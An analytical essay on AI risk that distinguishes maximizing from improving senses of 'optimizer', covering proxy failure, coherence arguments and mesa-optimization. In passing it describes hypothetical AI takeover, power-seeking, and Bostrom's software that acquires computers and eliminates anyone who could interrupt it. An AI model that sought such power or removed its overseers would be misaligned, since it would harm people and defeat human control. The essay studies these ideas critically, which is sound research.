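# Optimizer as maximizer and optimizer as improver: which AI risk arguments need which sense

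## The word "optimizer" and an example to test it on

In computing, economics and research on AI risk, an "optimizer" is something that raises a score or lowers a cost. Some writers use the word for a system that chooses the best option it has, while others use it for a process that gradually improves things and may stop well short of the best. Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI use both meanings, sometimes on the same page, but a danger shown for one kind of optimizer may not exist for the other.

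The looser meaning comes from machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and engineers call the procedure that adjusts them during training an "optimizer". The procedure measures the network's error on some examples, computes a small change to the weights that would reduce it, makes that change, and repeats. It can't be expected to find the best possible weights. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that under realistic conditions training always leaves a gap between the objective the designers specified and what the model does, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal function, the data are only a sample, and the search is imperfect.

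In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of a language model trained to act as an optimizer, which makes a clean example. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the steps of steepest descent on a bowl-shaped function. Steepest descent is a standard procedure for reaching the bottom by repeatedly stepping in the steepest downhill direction, and here every step had the same length. With a fixed step length, the procedure gets close to the bottom quickly enough but then usually overshoots it again and again. It improves its position for a long while, with no guarantee of ever landing on the best point.

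Economists mean something stricter. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a rational consumer as one who has fixed preferences and chooses the best bundle from any set she can afford. Suppose one good costs 1, another costs 2, and the consumer has 12 to spend and ranks bundles by multiplying the two quantities. Her best bundle is 6 of the cheaper good and 3 of the more expensive one, which scores 18. She never buys 4 of each, which would also cost 12 and is nearly as good, because it scores only 16. Osborne and Rubinstein claim that people often behave as if they did this calculation, though they don't believe that people actually do it.

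A *maximizer*, such as the consumer, chooses an option that no other available option beats on its objective. An *improver*, such as the training procedure, tends to raise a score step by step but is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

### How the two meanings run together

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) presents fears of an AI takeover as concerning systems that "optimize" for some state of affairs in the world, in the sense of bringing it about. A maximizer and an improver can both bring something about, and the phrase doesn't specify how hard the system pushes or when, if ever, it stops.

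*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that did most to establish the vocabulary, is loose in the same way. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that "score high" on an objective represented inside it. Training algorithms, which improve weights, and planning algorithms, which pick plans that do well, both count. A bottle cap doesn't, because although it holds water in very reliably, its designer did the searching. An output can score high without scoring highest, so plenty of improvers meet this definition. Yet when the paper explains why a trained network that ran such a search might be dangerous, the reason it gives is that the network would take "extremal actions" in trying to maximize its objective. Powerful search may tend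 to end in extremes, but that doesn't follow from the definition and needs a separate argument. The paper also assumes that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and acknowledges in a footnote that this needs more work.

The work on the bowl-shaped function also uses "optimizer" in two senses. In the blog post that accompanied their paper, Hägele and colleagues contrast their findings with the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined machine that coherently pursues a goal nobody wanted it to have, and with a "perfect optimizer" that researchers must constrain. The optimizer in their own experiment, however, takes fixed-length steps downhill. The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper on grounds other than this wording, chiefly its measure of incoherence.

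Critics of optimization can make the opposite mistake and treat all of it as the strict kind. *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique of AI's assumptions, says that optimization "assumes that more is always better". A process that stops at "good enough" doesn't depend on that assumption, and even a maximizer need not. If a thermostat minimizes the distance from 20 degrees, for example, 30 degrees is worse than 20. The essay then explains the phrase as meaning that an optimal point exists, which is a different and much weaker claim.

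Some authors state which sense they need, though most don't. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI system as a hindrance to the system's goals, and it states that its argument requires the system's behavior to be close to "maximization (or near-maximization)" of some objective. A reader can then check whether a particular system qualifies. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimization, acknowledges on its wiki that the terminology hasn't settled, and uses "optimizing system" for anything whose path goes up a given ordering of states, however far it gets.

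Using a word loosely does harm when it leads people to apply a conclusion about one kind of system to another. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, describes a case of this, though his two senses differ from the ones in this report. He distinguishes programs that solve an optimization problem from systems that push their surroundings in some direction. His example comes from *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that people use only to search for solutions. As its search grows more sophisticated, the software begins to plan how to search, and it may find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Skalse objects that nothing in the story explains how a strong problem-solver becomes an agent acting on the world. Commenters suggested that training could alter the program from outside until it became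 such an agent, or that a program looking for faster ways to compute might find one that involves acting on the outside world. Either explanation could be right, but each adds a premise with its own weak points, and using "optimizer" for both kinds of system had obscured the need for that premise.

The same care applies to calling a system a maximizer or an improver. Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that scores what the system did. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this training doesn't establish that the finished system maximizes reward. Anyone who argues from a system's incentives has to name the decision criterion they are modeling and give a reason to think that the system follows it.

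### Six plans

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to improve its emergency care. The hospital wants better care, so a plan's *true value* is how much it improves care. The system can't measure this directly, so it scores plans by how much they reduce recorded waiting times. This score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for true value. A system's *objective* is whatever quantity it scores its options by, which here is the proxy.

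| Plan | Proxy score | True value | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.30 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.25 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 0.10 |
| E | 9 | 3 | 0.04 |
| F | 10 | −20 | 0.01 |

The last column is the *base distribution*: how likely each plan would be if nothing selected for the objective, as when the hospital draws one at random from a box of staff suggestions. On average such a draw has a true value of

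0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × (−20) = 3.92.

Up to C, the proxy is perfectly accurate. It slightly overstates how good D is. E and F score even better but are worse for patients. F might be a scheme that keeps the sickest people off the register, so their waits aren't counted. F is rare, so somebody who drew twenty suggestions from the box, putting each one back, would have about an 82 percent chance of never seeing it and could become convinced that shorter recorded waits mean better care.

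The literature uses two more terms. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it may meet, so a "plan" in the table could be a single act or a whole policy. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. When the outcome is uncertain, *expected utility* is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. Every plan in the table has a certain result, so for a system whose utility is the proxy score, each plan's expected utility equals its proxy score.

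### Three rules

Now run three rules on the table, all of them working from the proxy score alone.

The maximizer compares all six plans and takes F.

The improver starts at A and at each step moves to the plan with the next higher score. After two steps it is at C, and after five it is at F.

The threshold rule goes through the plans in order from A and picks the first that scores at least 6, which is C. Systems that accept an option once it meets a set standard are called *satisficers*, and this is only one kind.

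| Rule | Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | F | 10 | −20 |
| Improver, two steps from A | C | 6 | 6 |
| Improver, five steps from A | F | 10 | −20 |
| Threshold of 6, from A upward | C | 6 | 6 |

Both the maximizer and the five-step improver do far worse than a blind draw from the box. The improver's result depends on when it stops. Its third step takes it to D, the best plan for patients. The fourth step raises the proxy by one point but lowers true value by 4, and the fifth raises the proxy by one more but lowers true value by 23. Both steps are improvements by the proxy, which is the only measure the process has, so nothing in the process indicates that it should stop at D. Making only small improvements therefore doesn't ensure safety unless something also limits how many are made.

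The threshold rule gives a good result here, but partly by luck, because it reaches C before F. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough. In their formal version of this rule, the choice depends on the scores, the threshold (which they call an aspiration level) and the order in which the options come up. With a threshold of 9, the rule takes E. With the threshold back at 6 but the search starting from F, it takes F immediately, because F scores 10.

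How close counts as "near-maximization" matters too. A system that accepts any plan within one point of the top score might choose E or F, whose true values differ by 23. If it accepts any plan within two points, it might also choose D. An argument that covers near-maximizers has to hold for the whole range of acceptable plans, or give some reason to think the system will end up at the top of that range.

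If only A, B and C are available, the maximizer and the threshold rule both take C, and the improver climbs to it. An observer would see all three end up at C and could fairly call each of them an optimizer. When D, E and F are added, the maximizer moves straight to F, and the improver starts toward F if it is still running. The threshold rule, which still searches from A upward, stays at C. Good conduct over a narrow range of options is therefore poor evidence about which rule a system follows, and that rule determines what happens when the range widens.

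Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a decision-maker who follows this kind of threshold rule always chooses as if picking the best option from some ranking. For the rule used here, one such ranking is C, D, E, F, B, A, which lists the acceptable plans in the order of search and then the unacceptable ones in reverse. The threshold rule therefore maximizes that ranking, but the ranking puts C above F, so a system that maximizes it has no tendency to choose F over C. Calling a system a maximizer is not very informative unless one also states what it maximizes. In the comparison above, "maximizer" means a system that maximizes the proxy score.

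The example can test arguments. If someone argues that a system optimizes a proxy and must therefore end in disaster, the argument needs a further premise, because a threshold rule in the table selects by the proxy and ends at C. The example doesn't show how often real proxies fail as badly as this one does at F, since the numbers are made up. If F had a true value of 11, the maximizer would do very well.

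Two well-known arguments need that test. One is that a proxy fails when selection pushes it to extremes, and the other is that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Which of them requires a maximizer, and which would also work for an improver or for a system that settles for "good enough"? Would such a system stay that way, or would it tend to become a maximizer or build one?

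## Maximizing: choosing the best available option

Mathematicians have a compact notation for what a maximizer does. If S is the set of available options and f is a function that gives each option a score, then

argmax f over S = {x in S : f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in S}.

The *argmax* is the set of options in S that score at least as high as every option in S. The maximum is the score those options reach. For the hospital's six plans, the maximum proxy score is 10 and the argmax is plan F. If two plans tied at 10, both would belong to the argmax and a maximizer could take either. The argmax can be empty, but only if there are infinitely many options. For example, someone trying to name the largest number below 1 has no best choice, because there is always a larger one.

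F is a *global* optimum, which means that no option in the set beats it. A *local* optimum only has to be unbeaten among its neighbors, so the term applies only once someone has decided which options count as neighbors. Suppose the plans stand in a row from A to F, and D has a proxy score of 5 instead of 8. C, with 6, then beats both B and D, which makes it a local optimum, although E and F score higher. A procedure that only moves to a better neighbor would climb to C and stop there, while a maximizer would still choose F.

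Many procedures can't guarantee an exact optimum but can come close to one. An option is *within ε (epsilon) of the best* if its score is no more than ε below the maximum, where ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose. Which options fall within a given tolerance depends on the scale of the scores. In the original table, a one-point tolerance includes both E and F. If the hospital doubled every score, a maximizer would choose as before, but a one-point tolerance would include only F. Calling a system a "near-maximizer" therefore means little until somebody fixes the scale.

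### The best of which options?

In this notation, S is given. Suppose a planning system considers only plans A to D and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It picks D, the best plan for patients. If the system considers all six plans with the same rule and objective, it picks F, the worst. Similarly, a system that draws a handful of plans from the box and keeps the top scorer maximizes only over its sample.

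No real agent considers everything it could do. A plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and a computer checking a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years. If each decision adds to the score independently of the others, 100 separate comparisons are enough, but many problems lack this structure. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that explicitly maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. Describing the world and its own acts more coarsely can make the problem manageable for an agent, but the agent then misses some of the world's complexity. For example, a hospital system with a single entry for "change how patients are registered" couldn't distinguish plan F from a harmless tidying of the files.

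"The best available option" may mean the best of everything the agent could do or the best of what it thought of. Formal work usually uses the first sense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent with one utility function who faces a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. In any such tree, the agent follows a strategy with the highest expected utility of any the tree allows, whether or not a real system would have thought of them all. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption.

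### Options that nobody can rank

A numerical score ranks every pair of plans, because any two numbers can be compared, but a person's preferences may leave some pairs unranked. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) pointed out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging the options. Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better.

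Maximal and optimal choices differ when two options can't be ranked. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), Sen imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may find that neither saving Nineveh nor saving the thousand people is at least as good as the other. Both choices are then maximal, but neither is optimal. He can still rule out anything clearly worse than both, such as letting all of Iraq be destroyed, and he has good reason to pick either of the remaining two.

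Ashraf's case may never be resolved, but other gaps are temporary. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better, though one of them probably is. Sen says the ass should eat from either haystack, since either is better than starving.

An unranked pair is different from a tie, and Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives a test that separates the two. An agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. In that case the agent has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

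No single score can represent such preferences. If the egg and the album had equal scores, the egg with a dollar would score higher than the album, and the agent would have to prefer it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still be a maximizer in the sense that it never takes an option when a better one is available. When the objective is a single number, as with the hospital's proxy, Sen's two standards coincide.

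### Procedure, result and representation

Calling a system a maximizer can be a claim about its *procedure*, that it scores its options, compares them and takes the top one. It can also be a claim about the *result*, that the system's choices are the best available, however it arrived at them. Or it can be a claim about *representation*, that the system's choices can be described as maximizing some function.

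A system can satisfy one of these claims without the others. An improver that climbs from A to F reaches the plan that scores best on the proxy without comparing all six plans. A system that compares all six follows the procedure, but it may still miss the best plan if its list contains a typing error. Bales works with the representation claim, on which advanced AI would behave *as if* it maximized expected utility, because someone who only wants to predict a system's behavior doesn't need to know how it works inside.

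The problem is that any system can be represented as a perfect maximizer. Whatever it does, one can assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. Bales gives the example of a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The trader seems to have made a mistake, but perhaps the trader values a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case every trade was a good one. *Defining optimization* applies the same reasoning to physical systems, since one could claim that a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it reached.

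A threshold rule can also be described as a maximizer. Suppose a function equals 1 for plans with a proxy score of at least 6 and 0 for the rest. The threshold rule stops at C, which maximizes this function. D, E and F maximize it equally well, so the function is consistent with the choice of C but doesn't predict it. Osborne and Rubinstein's ranking, which is also based on the order of search, does predict C.

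The claim gains content when somebody names one function in advance and uses it to predict choices from many different sets of options. Two hypotheses about the hospital's system make different predictions:

| Plans on offer | If it maximizes the proxy | If it has a threshold of 6 and searches from A upward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | C |
| A, D, F | F | D |
| B, C, E | E | C |

The first row can't distinguish between the hypotheses, but either of the others can. Some patterns of choice would also count against every fixed ranking. For example, if a system takes B when A, B and C are available but takes C when only B and C are available, no ranking without ties fits both choices.

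A defender could reply that "B when A is on offer" is a different option from plain B. If that is allowed, the hypothesis again excludes nothing, so the tester has to fix the description of the options as well as the function. Bales adds that the agent's beliefs need similar limits, since odd enough beliefs can also make any act look like the best one. A prediction about future AI therefore has to start with some knowledge of the systems' goals, which might come from studying current training methods or from an argument that capable systems tend to have simple goals.

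### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI risk have hoped to show from much weaker assumptions that advanced systems will maximize expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a main statement of this argument. It usually starts with an agent like the fruit trader, but with fixed tastes. If the agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, it will pay a penny for each trade and after three trades be back where it began, and it could go on paying. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) asks which requirements of rationality such cases can support. For a case to count, the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

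To get from there to expected utility, the argument uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between gambles:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
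- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when that chance is low enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The exploitation argument adds two premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the conditions can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way, because developers, competition between systems and AI-assisted research will all remove flaws that lead to losses. If both premises hold, advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

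Thornley rejects the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with losses. The Complete Class Theorem, which writers also cite, concerns strategies that do worse than they need to, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The argument therefore depends on the money pumps, and Thornley thinks the money pump for completeness fails.

Suppose an agent with a preferential gap holds the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap these for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it has lost a dollar for nothing. The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects the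 agent against every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, so long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can foresee its own later choices.

Thornley's agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so it is a maximizer by Sen's weaker standard. But it doesn't maximize expected utility as Tarsney defines it, because Tarsney's agent ranks possible futures without regard to its past choices. Thornley's agent refuses the egg because of what it gave up earlier, and if it had started with the album, it might have swapped it for the egg. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behavior rather than to describe how a system decides, though he doesn't develop the point.

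Bales's own objection to the first premise concerns continuity. An agent might be so averse to some outcome that it would never accept any risk of it, however small, in return for a better prize. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent chance of that outcome, and the same to remove a 1 percent or 0.01 percent chance. That may be unwise, but each penny reduces the risk, so the agent suffers no sure loss. This gap in the argument is fairly easy to fix, and he allows that one could assume continuity simply to keep the model manageable.

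The second premise is weaker. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards survive anyway, presumably because few people could run a money pump on them, which would require knowing the circular preferences and controlling the goods in question. Real exploiters tend to rely on fraud, force or better information, and perfectly consistent preferences give an agent no special protection against any of these. Consistency also takes effort and computation that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better.

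Bales ends with the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems some way toward behaving like expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations that they face often and in which others are likely to exploit them. Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximization as a working assumption, but is also skeptical that the exploitation argument can justify it.

The weaker claim is plausible, but arguments about AI risk need more than that claim alone. Even if the original argument succeeded, it would establish only a representation claim, without specifying the utility function. An agent that ranked plan C above everything else could satisfy all four axioms and would never choose F.

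### When looking further has a price

In the hospital example, comparing plans takes no time or money. Real search takes both, and once these count toward the objective, stopping early can be the maximizing choice. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of a 1961 paper by the economist George Stigler, a buyer should keep looking for a lower price until the benefit of one more search equals its cost.

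Suppose half the shops in a town charge 20 dollars for a lamp and half charge 30, and each visit takes time the buyer values at one dollar. A buyer who visits one shop expects to pay 25 dollars for the lamp. The lowest price found averages 22.50 dollars after two visits, 21.25 after three, and about 20.63 after four. The third visit saves 1.25 dollars on average, which is more than the value of the time it takes, but the fourth saves only about 0.63. A buyer who has to fix the number of visits beforehand therefore does best with three, for an average total of 24.25 dollars including time.

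A buyer who can decide after each visit does better. At a shop that charges 30 dollars, one more visit costs 1 and has an even chance of saving 10, so it saves 5 on average. At a shop that charges 20, another visit can't save anything. The best rule is to buy as soon as the price is 20, which takes two visits on average and brings the average total down to 22. *Price Differences in Almost Competitive Markets* models buyers similarly. They maximize their expected gain from the purchase minus the cost of searching, and they revise their beliefs about prices as they search.

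This maximizing buyer follows a threshold rule, so on an ordinary shopping trip they would look just like a satisficer. Telling them apart requires changing the cost of searching. If each visit cost 6 dollars, the maximizing buyer would take the lamp at the first shop whatever its price, while a satisficer with a fixed limit of 20 dollars would keep looking if that lamp cost more.

Having to spend resources on search can also restrain a system that maximizes a bad proxy, at least for a while. Suppose the hospital's system examines plans in order from A and loses 1.5 points for each one it examines. The best place to stop is then D, which gives it 8 − 6 = 2 points. If computation gets cheaper and the system loses only half a point per plan, the best place to stop is F, which gives it 10 − 3 = 7 points.

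Accounting for the time and effort of searching raises a further problem, because working out when to stop also takes time. If the calculation takes an afternoon and saves two dollars, the buyer would have done better to skip it. But deciding whether to skip it also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision. At some point the agent has to stop because of a habit, a time limit or a setting chosen by its designer, without having calculated that this was the best point to stop.

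No agent, then, can make every decision by maximizing, including the decision about when to stop deliberating. It could still get the best result if its stopping rule happened to be the right one, or if training on many similar problems had found that rule. Bales reports the objection that if an agent always chooses as though it had maximized, its dispositions already contain the solution to an intractable problem, which something must have solved to produce them. He replies that a manageable process might still approximate the right choices, and that expected utility theory would then describe the agent well, though not perfectly.

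## Optimizing as improving or steering

If no agent can maximize in every decision, much of what people call optimizing must fall short of maximizing. Several definitions of optimizing are in use. One is based on how improbable the result is. Under another, a system optimizes if it returns to a target after a disturbance, and under another, if it searches through possibilities internally. A definition justifies calling a system a maximizer only if it requires the system to reach the best option.

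We can compare the definitions using five cases: a ball rolling into a valley, a thermostat, gradient descent (the usual way to train neural networks), natural selection, and a clerk who draws once from the hospital's suggestion box and happens to get plan F.

### Counting improbability in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a number for how much optimization went into a result. Take the outcome that a process reached and work out the probability that chance alone would have done at least as well. Then

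bits = −log₂ P(a score at least as high as the one reached),

where the probability comes from the base distribution. A result that chance would match half the time has one bit, and each further bit halves the probability. The number of bits measures the *selection pressure* behind a result.

For plan C, the chance that a blind draw does at least as well is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.40, which gives about 1.3 bits.

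| Plan | Proxy score | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits | Average number of blind draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C | 6 | 0.40 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| D | 8 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| E | 9 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 20 |
| F | 10 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 |

The last column gives the average number of draws needed to find a plan that scores at least as high. Each extra bit doubles this number.

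On this measure, the maximizer's choice of F is the end of a scale that also includes C. Yudkowsky uses a Toyota Corolla to make the same point in a companion essay, *Optimization* (2008). The car isn't optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is still highly optimized, because almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car.

A result can be very improbable and still fall well short of the best. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions, each with one right answer, and coin flips would otherwise settle them. Getting all 100 right takes 100 bits. Getting at least 90 right, which allows up to ten mistakes, takes about 56 bits. Someone who made a trillion random plans would almost certainly never see one that good.

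A high enough bit requirement leaves only the best option. In the hospital example, requiring more than 4.4 bits leaves only F. In the example with 100 decisions, the requirement must exceed about 93 bits to rule out every plan with a mistake. Strong selection pressure amounts to maximization only when it is close to the limit the options allow.

### What the number depends on

The same plan can get very different scores under different base distributions. If the hospital treated all six plans as equally likely, F would have 2.6 bits instead of 6.6. Splitting F into ten slightly different versions, each as likely as any other plan, would lower its score to 0.6 bits. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one critic argues that choosing the distribution is practically the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a sensible distribution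 has to take the surroundings into account. But anyone who knows how likely a taco is in each place has already worked out most of what the measure was supposed to provide.

The number of bits also depends on the ranking, so a plan can only be called optimized relative to some standard. F has 6.6 bits when plans are ranked by the proxy, but none when they are ranked by true value, because it is then the worst plan. D is the best plan by true value and has 3.3 bits on that ranking.

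Commenters on Yudkowsky's essays objected that the measure leaves out effort. A clerk who goes through hundreds of suggestions to find F gets the same 6.6 bits as one who thinks of it in a minute. If effort doesn't count, checking every possibility is usually the best method. Yudkowsky treats efficiency separately, and *Optimization* suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

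A less obvious problem is that bits reflect only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Suppose one system always delivers plan D, and another flips a fair coin between A and F. Their average proxy scores are 8 and 6, so a system that maximized the expected proxy score would prefer D. But D has 2.7 bits and the coin flip averages 3.3, so a system that maximized expected bits would prefer the coin flip.

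*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair this by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. It replaces the probability of getting a result at least this good with the share of the expected gain over the worst outcome that comes from such results. With A as the worst plan, F then has 5 bits and C about 0.4. But an outcome with no chance of happening can change these values. Adding an imaginary plan with a proxy score of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises F back to about 6.6 bits. As the imaginary plan gets worse, the repaired measure gets closer to the original one.

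The same post discusses John Wentworth's alternative, which translates utilities into probabilities so that each extra unit of expected utility counts as one extra bit. Doubling all the utilities then doubles the number of bits, even though the preferences haven't changed.

There is a mathematical reason why a good repair is hard to find. Suppose a measure of optimization must meet these conditions:

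- It changes smoothly when probabilities or utilities do.
- It stays the same when someone adds a constant to every utility or multiplies them all by a positive number.
- It is zero when expected utility is no higher or lower than under the base distribution.
- It goes up whenever expected utility does.
- For a gamble between two actions, it is the average of their two values, weighted by their chances.

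The last condition means that the measure is an average of some score for each outcome. Since this average must rank every gamble in the same order as expected utility, the score must be the utility function with a different zero and unit. A measure that meets all five conditions is therefore expected utility, counted from the base distribution's expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant, a coauthor of the paper on learned optimization, has suggested giving up the averaging condition. He instead measures the smallest change to the base distribution that would make its average at least as good as the plan's score. If the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, plan C gets about 0.25 bits. Plan F gets infinitely many, because the average can reach 10 only if F is certain. The best option is special on this measure,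 but lesser improvements still count.

### Luck

The clerk who pulls out F on the first try also gets 6.6 bits, although no process directed the draw. To avoid this, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests rating an action by the average bits of its possible results. A single blind draw from the box then gets about 1.0 bit, however good the result. This score is low, but it is still above zero even though the draw involves no selection.

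An improbable result isn't always evidence of an optimizer either, as a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out. Suppose the hospital knows that either a blind draw or a proxy maximizer chose the plan, and the plan is E. A blind draw does this well only one time in 20, but the hospital can be sure that one chose E, because a proxy maximizer would have chosen F. To find out what produced a result, one has to compare how likely each possible cause was to produce it.

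Repetition makes chance a less likely explanation. If the clerk draws F three days in a row, replacing it each time, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a million, which is reason enough to check the box. Yudkowsky would call a process optimizing only if supposing that it has a goal makes its results easier to predict. When the computer Deep Blue plays chess against a weaker player, it is much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. But for a coin that always lands on heads, "it always lands on heads" is already the best prediction, and supposing that the coin has a goal doesn't improve it.

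### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

The ball in the valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Moving billiard balls don't, because nudging one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. Builders with a blueprint do qualify, because if someone takes down a wall, they rebuild it.

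Flint applies the definition to the builders and the bricks together, since he thinks one often can't separate what does the optimizing from what it acts on. A tree grows toward its full size and may sprout again from a stump, but no single part of it is responsible. His definition also allows for degrees. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the ball and robot together can cope with more disturbances than the ball alone. But an error in a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot.

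The target doesn't have to be the best state. If a valley has several hollows, Flint counts all of them as targets, including the shallow ones. A hospital system might search for a new plan whenever the current one scores below 6, and stop at the first that scores 6 or more. Its target set is then C, D, E and F. It is an optimizing system because it returns to that set after any disturbance that leaves the system itself intact, but it isn't a maximizer because it accepts any plan in the set.

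A system can also be a maximizer without being an optimizing system. Suppose a program compares the six plans, prints F and switches off. If someone then crosses out F and writes B, nothing corrects the page. Similarly, a program can find the highest point of 12x − x² with a formula that gives x = 6 immediately, without moving towards it from a starting point. Treating whatever was in the computer's memory beforehand as the starting state would stretch the definition so far that a program that only prints the number 4 would also qualify.

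The edge of the basin can be hard to find even in a good example. Flint describes a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts at 1 and takes small steps down the slope, and if someone overwrites the current estimate, later steps correct it. He says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, but the code he prints doesn't work from all of them. From −1 it goes to minus the square root of 2. From 0, the top of a hump between two valleys, it stops immediately because the slope there is zero. From 100 each step overshoots by more than the last.

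A more serious objection is that Flint never specifies how small the target set must be. If a system can start from any of the hospital's six plans and always ends up at a plan other than A, five of the six states are targets, and it is unclear whether that counts as small. Flint does say that a system whose target contains nearly every state is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. His example is the universe, which drifts toward disorder, but nearly all of its possible arrangements are disordered.

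To fix this, we could measure the target's share of the basin, perhaps in bits, but the result would depend on what we count as part of the system. If the hospital's system also switches off ten lamps whenever it runs, and each lamp can start on or off, there are 1,024 times as many starting states but no more final states. That adds ten bits without changing how the system chooses plans.

Some goals have no final target. A person who wants as much money as possible will always prefer a higher bank balance, and Flint notes that this goal has a continuous gradient instead of a fixed endpoint. His definition therefore fits the system that stops at 6 more neatly than the open-ended maximizer that people usually worry about.

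### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer partly by its internal search, so two systems that always behave alike can differ in whether they are optimizers. If one system compares plans A, B and C and prints C, while another follows a stored instruction to print C, only the first is an optimizer.

The search has to look for high scores but need not look for the highest, and the paper's glossary likewise requires only elements that "do well". The glossary also lists a "local optimization process", an optimizer that searches by hill-climbing and can get stuck on a local optimum. Even a system that draws two suggestions from the box and keeps the higher-scoring one would meet the definition.

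The paper uses the definition to separate two layers of search. Training searches for good weights, which makes it the *base optimizer*. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose developers train an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to look for red things would go to the furniture. This failure comes from the objective the agent learned, so it would occur even if the agent stopped at the first red chair rather than searching for the best red object or the shortest way to one.

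### Selecting and steering

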